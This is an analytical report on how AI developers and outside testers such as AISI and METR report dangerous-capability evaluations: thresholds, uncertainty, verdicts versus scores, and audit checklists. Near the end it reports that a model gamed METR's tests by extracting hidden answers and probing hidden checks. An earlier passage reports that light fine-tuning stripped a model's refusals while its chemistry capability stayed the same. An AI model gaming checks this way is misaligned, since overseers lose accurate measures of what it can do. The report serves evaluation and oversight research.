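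The warning level lets readers tell the two series apart. They learn that Ash started far from the cut-off and then closed the gap quickly, and they get one release's notice before it crosses. The warning is less useful for Elm because it has been in place since the first release, so readers can't tell from it when Elm will cross. Google's cyber alert threshold has the same drawback. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to designing AI tests, recommends testing both at the dangerous level and within a certain margin of it, so that testers can see progress.

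A warning level also narrows a reader's estimate of a single model's true rate. Suppose a reader of Hazel's 48-question result initially considered every true rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After the verdict "below", the reader should expect a true rate of about 30%. If the company adds that Hazel scored at least 50%, that estimate should rise to about 54%.

Exact scores would not always reveal a trend either. On a 48-question test, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so Elm's rise of 6 points over four releases could easily be luck. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because models tend to miss the same questions and some of the random error cancels out. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 7 points, which is still more than the 6-point rise. To make this comparison,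 outsiders need both models' results on each question or the correlation between the two sets of results.

### What crossing dates can show

Statisticians call a value interval-censored when it is known only to lie within a range. Every score reported as a band is interval-censored, and so is every date on which scores crossed a threshold. Suppose a company tests its newest model in January, May and September. The January model scores below 50%, the May model between 50% and 60%, and the September model above 60%. If scores only ever rise, the company's models passed 50% between January and May, and 60% between May and September.

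The two crossings were therefore less than eight months apart, so the company's models gained the 10 points from 50% to 60% at an average of more than 1.25 points a month. These dates set no upper limit on the speed, because the models could have passed 50% the day before the May test and 60% the day after. A reader can calculate an upper limit when models stay in one band. If the May, September and following January models had all scored between 50% and 60%, the gain over those eight months would have been less than 10 points.

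A reader can calculate even less from a one-sided bound. If two successive models "can complete tasks of at least ten hours", the second could be no better than the first or many times better.

Tests can also miss a crossing that has already happened. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests that never overstate what an AI system can do but sometimes understate it, so the highest level of danger that testers detect is a lower bound on the real level. In this model, the chance of detecting a crossing grows as the system moves further past the threshold, at a rate that depends on how sensitive the tests are in that range. If the sensitivity were constant at 0.1 per point, an invented figure, testers would have a 39% chance of detecting the crossing when the system is 5 points past the threshold and an 86% chance at 20 points. On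 these assumptions, a reader who sees a "below" verdict in May and an "above" verdict in September can conclude that the system crossed the threshold by September, but not that it crossed after May.

These limits on speed depend on a common numerical scale. OpenAI's High and Critical levels have no numerical scale, so readers learn the order and dates of the crossings but can't calculate a rate. A chart that numbered the levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 would appear to show a rate, but only by assuming equal steps. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, a review of statistical modelling, notes that coding categories as 1, 2, 3 or as 1, 2, 4 implies a metric. If a model climbs one level a year, its progress looks steady under the first coding and speeds up under the second.

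### The cost of splitting a scale in two

Psychologists and medical researchers have long split continuous measurements into "high" and "low", and statisticians have worked out what information this loses. The loss matters to anyone studying many models at once, such as a researcher who has only the verdicts and wants to know whether models with higher scores on a cyber test appear more often in real attacks.

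Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the effect on a correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities move together that runs from −1 to 1. If both quantities follow a joint normal distribution and the researcher splits one of them at its average, the correlation falls to 0.798 of its original value. A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.24. For a cut at any other point, the multiplier is:

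h ÷ √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of cases on one side of the cut and h is the height of the normal curve at the cut. Splitting at the average gives a multiplier of 0.399 ÷ 0.5, or 0.798. The loss grows as the cut moves away from the average. At one standard deviation, where about 16% of cases fall on the smaller side, the multiplier is 0.66. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities may well be at least that far from the average, since developers want them to pick out unusual models.

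If the true correlation is 0.30, the researcher would need exact scores for 84 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. She would need 133 models if she had only verdicts split at the average, and more than twice as many as with scores if the threshold were one standard deviation from the average. She would struggle to find that many models from different developers tested in the same way. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) compare a median split to throwing away a third of the data. They found the loss can be quite small with four or five groups.

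Splitting also distorts comparisons between individual cases. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, describe four people, A to D, along a scale. B and C are close together on either side of the median, and A and D are at opposite ends. A median split treats A and B as identical, and B and C as being as different as A and D. A reader of verdicts would make the same mistake about models that scored 59% and 61%.

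In a small sample, splitting scores into two groups can make a correlation look stronger by chance. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.10, and in 41% of them the correlation rose after the split. In another example, they used two related measurements, one of which had no effect of its own. After they split both, that measurement appeared to have a statistically significant effect. Researchers should therefore be suspicious of a strong pattern in a few dozen verdicts.

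Cohen's exact multipliers hold for normal data and a straight-line relationship. He thought they might be up to 15% higher in real data, and that splitting could even raise a correlation where the relationship jumps at one point. Such a jump is possible for dangerous capabilities. If a novice can build a weapon only when a model helps with every step, a model that helps with nine steps out of ten may be nearly harmless, and a cut-off between nine and ten would lose little information. But the developer would have to know where the jump was, and a multiple-choice test is unlikely to show it. Models in the same family also resemble one another, so a hundred models contain less information than a hundred of Cohen's independent cases would.

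### Reading "cannot rule out" as a probability

"Cannot rule out" can be read as a range of probabilities. Suppose a company estimates the chance that a model has reached the threshold. It rules out the capability if the chance is below 10%, declares that the model has reached the threshold if the chance is above 90%, and writes "cannot rule out" for anything in between.

Suppose also that the company measures ability on a scale with a threshold of 60, and that its uncertainty about the true value follows a normal curve.

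| Best estimate of ability | Standard deviation | Chance of being above 60 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 8% | Ruled out |
| 50 | 12 | 20% | Cannot rule out |
| 55 | 3.5 | 8% | Ruled out |

The first two models have the same estimated ability, but the second gets the more worrying verdict because the company is less certain of its estimate. The company may have had less time to test that model, or may suspect that better prompting would have drawn out more ability. The third model is closer to the threshold than either, but the company can rule out the capability because it measured the model's ability more precisely.

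The 10% limit depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the company does best to act once the chance of danger exceeds 10%. If it later decides that a miss is 19 times as bad, the limit falls to 5%, and all three models in the table get "cannot rule out". When a new model gets this verdict and the previous one didn't, readers can't tell whether the new model is more capable, the evidence is weaker or the company has become more cautious. Developers may also choose their words for commercial reasons.

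Two models with the same "cannot rule out" verdict can also differ widely, since this company would use the phrase at both 12% and 85%. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds should be quantitative and allow for uncertainty, "so that we know when we are approaching them". They propose estimating overall risk with Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of many separate events, such as whether a model can write a convincing phishing message and whether a victim's defences would stop it. If the company published the result, readers would see a rise from 12% to 85% that the verdict would not show. Many of the inputs would have to be expert guesses, so the percentage could look more precise than it was, but readers could at least see which guesses had changed between two models.

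### Adding public benchmark scores

Readers can recover some of the lost detail if a company publishes scores on ordinary benchmarks alongside its verdicts. Suppose the Ash models score 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% on a public biology benchmark, and the Elm models score 65%, 67%, 69% and 71%. Readers can see that the Ash series is improving faster, even without a warning level. They can also roughly locate each company's threshold on the public scale. The third Ash model got "below" and the fourth got "above", so the Ash threshold corresponds to a public score between 60% and 75%, provided that the public and secret tests rank the models in the same order.

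A public score also affects how much a reader learns from a verdict. Suppose the company published both scores for several older models, and a reader uses these and Hazel's public score to predict that Hazel will score 55% on the secret test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The reader already expects a verdict of "below 60%", so it lowers the prediction only to about 54%. If Hazel's public score had led the reader to predict 65%, the same verdict would have been a surprise and would have lowered the prediction to about 57%. The reader would then also have reason to ask whether the secret test failed to draw out Hazel's full ability.

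There may be an innocent explanation. The company could have removed dangerous biology from Hazel's training data, which might lower the secret score and leave the public one high. Or Hazel could have seen the public questions during training, which would inflate the public score. Even if the two tests' scores have a correlation of 0.8, knowing the public score leaves 60% of the original spread in the secret scores, and a correlation of 0.95 still leaves 31%. Outsiders need the secret scores of some earlier models to estimate the correlation.

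## Audits of whether published verdicts can be checked

To judge how far to trust a verdict, a reader needs the cut-off, the uncertainty in the score, and the results that would have led to the opposite verdict. Since 2025, several research groups have used checklists to see whether developers' documents contain this kind of information. The groups mostly don't test the models themselves, so they can find out whether an outsider could check a verdict, but not whether the verdict is right.

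### STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, in August 2025. The three lead authors each wrote a draft, then merged the drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a nearly final version to grade two real model reports, so that the team could reword criteria that the graders interpreted differently from one another.

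STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is meant to help assess, how the testers built and marked it, elicitation, results, baselines, and interpretation. A report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that a benchmark's creators published elsewhere if the report leaves them out.

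Four of the criteria matter most to someone trying to check a verdict.

| Subject | Needed for half a point | Also needed for the full point |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | Whether the result could be strong evidence for or against the capability | The score ranges that would rule it in or out, the reason for them, and whether the testers chose them before the test |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of times the testers ran the test |
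| Falsification | The evidence that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body |
| Near future | How performance might improve in the next three to six months | The reason, and a rough estimate of when a model in the same family might reach a threshold |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate falsification with a hypothetical developer that tells the British and American government institutes, before testing, what would make it raise a model's risk level. At least three of five conditions would have to be met. They include the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, novices doing at least 30 percentage points better with its help, and testers getting past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. The other two concern internal threat scenarios and the opinion of an expert panel. A reader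 who has this rule and the five results can work out the verdict and notice if the developer announces a different one. The reader also gets some idea of how close the model is to the higher level, since a model that meets two conditions is one short.

A company that published only the verdict on Larch would get almost no points. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all 28 criteria, which include disclosing how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. Developers can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if an outside body has seen those details and vouches for them.

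A report can earn full marks even if its verdict is wrong. A developer could choose a useless cut-off, register it in advance, describe the test perfectly and then wrongly announce that a dangerous model was safe. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report on badly flawed tests can meet their standard, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later proposal for documenting AI tests, has the same limitation and warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high score for complete documentation as proof that its testing was rigorous.

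### The reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Of the seven developers that the Future of Life Institute compared that July, three had published no biological or chemical tests for their main model, and a fourth, Meta, had published no numbers. The findings therefore describe some of the industry's better reporting. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to fit it.

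For most of the tests, two analysts separately graded what the developer had written and gave reasons for each grade. Only one analyst did the first grading of the Gemini report. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by vote. The team sent its assessments to each company's safety staff and considered their objections before finalising the grades.

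Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria, probably because five of STREAM's 28 are alternatives to others. For example, a developer describes either its human graders or its grading software. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were each met fully by one or more. No report met any of the remaining seven, even partly.

Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports. The companies met far fewer criteria for any single test. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's highest count for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. These counts include criteria that the companies met only partly.

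Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in virology experiments. Readers need both human scores and confidence intervals to judge whether a model has overtaken the experts or scored higher by chance on these questions. Of the two, Google published only confidence intervals, while OpenAI and Anthropic published only human scores.

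The seven criteria that nobody met included sample questions, full details of elicitation and the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether these asked for facts or for a workable plan. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have feared that sample questions would reveal something dangerous or end up in future models' training data. They recommend publishing a single question with details such as the name of the pathogen blacked out.

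The missing falsification conditions matter most for checking a verdict. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds before testing, and Reed and colleagues ask it to publish more about them. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine the results if a model passed some tests and failed others. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together rather than commit to a formula. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would have raised the risk level, and the company could revise that set later if it explained why.

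Reed and colleagues caution that three reports from one spring may not represent the industry, and that other graders could reasonably disagree with some of their marks. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro beside human experts

Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six sets of multiple-choice questions alongside those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better, but they could not tell whether any of the models was good at biology.

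Reed and colleagues compared Google's figures with human experts' scores on the same benchmarks, which they took from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six benchmarks. On the other three, the differences were small enough that they might have been due to chance.

On the virology test the comparison isn't a fair one. The experts took a harder version, in which they had to pick out every correct answer, while Gemini had to choose only one. This probably makes the model look better against the experts than it was. (The easier format can also hide progress, as SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, found when it retested OpenAI's o1 and o3.)

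Google concluded that the model did not yet help consistently or completely with the key stages of making a weapon. Expert-level results on multiple-choice questions don't contradict this verdict, but they can't rule the capability out. Google must therefore have relied mainly on other evidence, presumably the open-ended assessments by specialists that it mentioned without publishing detailed results. Once the human scores are added, readers can see six results that look worrying, but not the evidence the verdict depends on.

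### Scores that don't explain the verdict

OpenAI published more about o3's biology results, but it also did not explain why they put o3 "on the cusp" of High rather than just above it, or what result would have changed its verdict. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered the test close to saturation, meaning that it could hardly register further improvement.

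Cyber security verdicts had the same problem. OpenAI placed its models below the threshold partly because they solved too few professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but it did not state what share would have been enough. Its Deep Research system had solved 70%. Anthropic published exact counts for some of Claude Opus 4's cyber tests, but for three simulated networks it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already broken through two of them, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic concluded that the model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities.

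Readers also could not reconstruct why Anthropic reached different verdicts on its two Claude 4 models. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its threshold for weapons, but it found that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model, was below it. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is some evidence, but a weaker model can still be dangerous. Earlier that year, Anthropic had announced that Sonnet 3.7's results had saturated its version of LAB-Bench and that it no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it recorded that both models were below the test's threshold without mentioning the earlier warning.

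A developer that has good evidence it can't publish can still explain how much weight it gave that evidence. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' sample texts, the developer reports that it ran 12 threat scenarios too sensitive to describe, that it treated them as important evidence, and that they supported its verdict. Explaining a verdict this way takes much less work than running better tests, because the staff who reached the verdict must already have had reasons for it.

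Readers also need to know how the testers calculated the score. On its only test of AI research ability, Google first reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the same model's score, allowing several attempts at each task, and got about 0.72. Allowing several attempts may be closer to real use, since a person can often try again and keep the best answer.

An overall score may also be a poor measure of the abilities that matter. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. Suppose every recent model solves the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. If the overall score rises from 84% to 92%, the share of the 20 harder tasks solved has risen from 20% to 60%. A developer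 that published results by difficulty would show readers this change, which looks modest in the overall score.

### A verdict as the minimum

Developers and governments could instead agree on a lower standard for public reports and a higher one for reports to officials. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend that companies at least publish whether a model has crossed specific capability thresholds. Where full publication would be dangerous, they recommend giving the methods and results to government institutes. Such a public report would fall well short of STREAM, which requires scores and uncertainty measures.

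Bowen and colleagues consider a verdict the least a company should publish. They praise OpenAI's report on o1 for its specific results and call it a valuable precedent, though they don't explicitly say that publishing scores is better practice. They also criticise Meta, which reported only that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift" in malicious actors' abilities from Llama 3.1. Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards.

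Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Bowen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B on a small set of examples that included 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Its refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, fell from 85% to 6%, while its score on multiple-choice chemistry questions stayed at 64%.

In another experiment, they gave four models about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then turned some of the questions into openly dangerous requests and kept 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three models complied with 10% to 15%.

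Bowen and colleagues consider two possible limits on the chemistry score. If scores above 60% are unacceptable, the two OpenAI models are too capable to release without strong safeguards, and GPT-4o's safeguards are inadequate. If scores up to 80% are acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release. A reader who has the scores can apply either limit. But if a company used the 80% limit and published only verdicts, all four models would be reported as "below", and a reader who preferred the 60% limit could not tell which models exceeded it.

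### The policies that define the thresholds

Even a well-explained verdict is hard to check if the threshold is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all the policies would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall by copying one another.

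Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the policies contain words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions for applying them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can hardly predict what a company will decide, or check afterwards whether it kept its commitments. Some companies also judge risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

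Companies sometimes weaken a commitment when they revise a policy. Without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a weakened commitment from a sensible correction. They often can't rely on a check inside the company either, since seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who in other industries can examine decisions they took no part in.

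These percentages measure what companies have put in writing. A company could follow stricter rules than its published ones, or ignore the published ones. Stelling and colleagues also grade whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. They note that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. Their study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't hold companies to their policies than that the companies manage risk badly.

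### Claims that outsiders could verify

*From Claim to Check* examined 61 individual claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and asked whether an outsider could verify each one using only the information released with it. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, passed. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to what was needed to repeat the evaluation. Developers can fix ambiguous wording without revealing anything about a dangerous capability. The other two obstacles are harder to remove because publishing a full procedure might help attackers or competitors, and providing access takes money and staff time.

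*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, set rules for such claims, explicitly including statements that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that reports state who the evaluators were, what resources they had access to and how their work was reviewed. A reader might trust a "below" verdict more if the testers had full access to the model than if they had only the public version.

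In 2026, limited access still kept outsiders from checking some results, even when the developer published a lot. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* credits Anthropic with disclosing more about model comparisons and contamination (when a model has seen test questions in training) than OpenAI or Google did in the system cards it reviewed. But some of the headline results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, large computing budgets or model settings that the public can't use. Outsiders can compare those scores with a threshold, but they can't repeat the tests.

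## Independent scored tests compared with the verdicts

OpenAI's published cyber level for its strongest models stayed at High from February to August 2026. During those months, two outside testers, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, ran their own tests on some of the same models and published scores. Their results show a lot of progress that the level did not reflect. But a few of their numbers were misleading if taken at face value, and in those cases a vaguer statement was more accurate.

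### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attack exercises. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which nobody defends. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

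In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Its seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack. Readers had no such detail about the 13 full attacks that Gemini 3 Pro failed to complete in Google's test.

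A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the completion rates are uncertain. The Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for 3 completions out of 10, and 31% to 83% for 6 out of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more completions would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A real improvement is more likely given the results on the industrial range, which the earlier version had never completed. A developer that reported one level for "Claude Mythos Preview" would have shown no difference between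 the two versions.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones and came close to completing it on average. OpenAI rated the model High, the same level it had given GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is a company network with much stronger security and no planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

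Here the range separated the two models in the same way as OpenAI's levels, which were High for GPT-5.6 Sol and Critical for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also announced the Critical rating three months before AISI published its result, so people who followed only the verdicts were warned earlier.

Some exact scores gave readers much less idea of the difference. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an AI security company compared the same two models on tests of individual skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On evading detection they scored 52% and 51%. Anyone who saw only these figures would have thought the models nearly equal, although one of them solved Zero Energy every time and the other never did. (The gap was wider on finding and exploiting software flaws, at 100% against 85%.)

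The perfect record on Zero Energy is also easy to misread, because a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. AISI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", a word that also appears in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

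### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also gives models a set of smaller, self-contained cyber tasks and estimates how long an expert would need for each. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

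In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow to 2.8 times its length at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend. Nobody could have worked out any of these rates from OpenAI's move to High in February.

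Rates and lags are useful for planning. AISI has measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to catch up with the leading closed ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used a lag of four to six months to predict that open models will probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. In July, AISI wrote in its summary of a joint test with CAISI, its American counterpart, that the open-weight model Kimi K3 "trails" the leading closed US models. A reader could not make a forecast like the NCSC's from that summary alone.

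The time horizons are less reliable than the trend. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per task so that results are comparable over time. This limit understates what recent models can do, and the institute has found that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models seem to be improving. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. But the doubling time in the February analysis stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out.

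METR's time horizons for software tasks can likewise be good evidence of how fast capabilities are improving but poor evidence of how far a model is from a threshold. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic assumptions about the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were systematically too long or too short by about as much as individual people differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. This error would mostly cancel out of the trend because it affects old and new models alike, but it would remain when someone compares a single model's horizon with a fixed threshold.

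### The same score for a weaker and a stronger model

In its report on o3, OpenAI gave the model's score on a single-answer multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test. o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1, so a reader would naturally have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory.

SecureBio later gave both models the harder format, which requires every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so its scores aren't perfectly comparable with SecureBio's, but Reed and colleagues consider the improvement meaningful.

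They suggest that the easier format may have been saturated, so that a better model could hardly score any higher. Saturation usually happens near 100%, but it can happen much lower if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. The easier format also gives a model that recognises one correct statement and is unsure about the others the same point as a model that understands the whole problem.

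OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning was more helpful than its score here, since nobody would have guessed it from two identical results of 59%.

Reporting a band instead of a score would not have helped, though. If OpenAI had reported that both models scored "between 50% and 60%", readers would still have seen no change. They needed a harder test, or a note that this one might no longer detect improvement.

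### What a time horizon measures

METR usually reports the horizon for a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. A simple curve of this kind is:

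chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and b is 1. Its chance of success is 67% on a two-hour task and 33% on an eight-hour one, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of one hour or less. Its horizon is therefore 4 hours by METR's usual 50% measure and 1 hour by the 80% measure AISI uses.

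The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and a model may finish a four-hour task in much less time. A model also doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

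Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 of these tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

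METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He may be right about ordinary research but wrong about some dangerous uses, since an attacker who wants a password also has a clear goal and an easy way to check success.

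### Why METR wrote "at least 16 hours"

METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR called this result the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

A simpler example shows what happens when a test runs out of hard tasks. Suppose the six longest tasks in a collection each take a person 12 hours, and a model solves all six. With the curve above and b set at 1, the chance of that result depends on the model's true horizon:

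| True horizon | Chance of solving all six tasks |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2% |
| 24 hours | 9% |
| 120 hours | 56% |
| 1,200 hours | 94% |

The testers can be fairly confident that the horizon is longer than 12 hours, because a model with a horizon that short would rarely solve all six. But the result supports only a lower bound. It provides no evidence against a horizon of 1,200 hours, since longer horizons fit the data better. A program that calculated the best estimate would therefore give either a number without limit or one that came mostly from its author's assumptions.

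AISI had this problem with its own cyber tasks. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

METR's case was less extreme because METR could still give an interval. But if it had announced a single figure for Mythos Preview, say 22.4 hours, readers would have compared it with the next model's and calculated a growth rate. The figure would have depended heavily on a few long tasks, and one more success or failure among them might have changed it by hours. Publishing it would have been false precision, which is reporting a result more exactly than the evidence allows. METR instead reported "at least 16 hours", which showed that the test had reached its limit.

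The wording is also flawed. The interval starts at 8.5 hours, so METR had not shown with 95% confidence that the horizon was 16 hours or more. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond roughly 16 hours. A reader who took 16 hours as a guaranteed minimum would have been too confident, and could only find that out from the interval.

### Three horizons for one model

METR had more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking. METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three rules:

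| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below Mythos Preview under the first rule and well above it under the other two. Each rule can be defended. Counting cheating as failure seems fair because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, though it might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving those attempts out avoids having to count them as failures or successes, but it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Someone worried about cyber attacks might reasonably count some cheating as success, because getting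 around a computer system's rules is close to what an attacker does.

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested the model was not far ahead of competing models.

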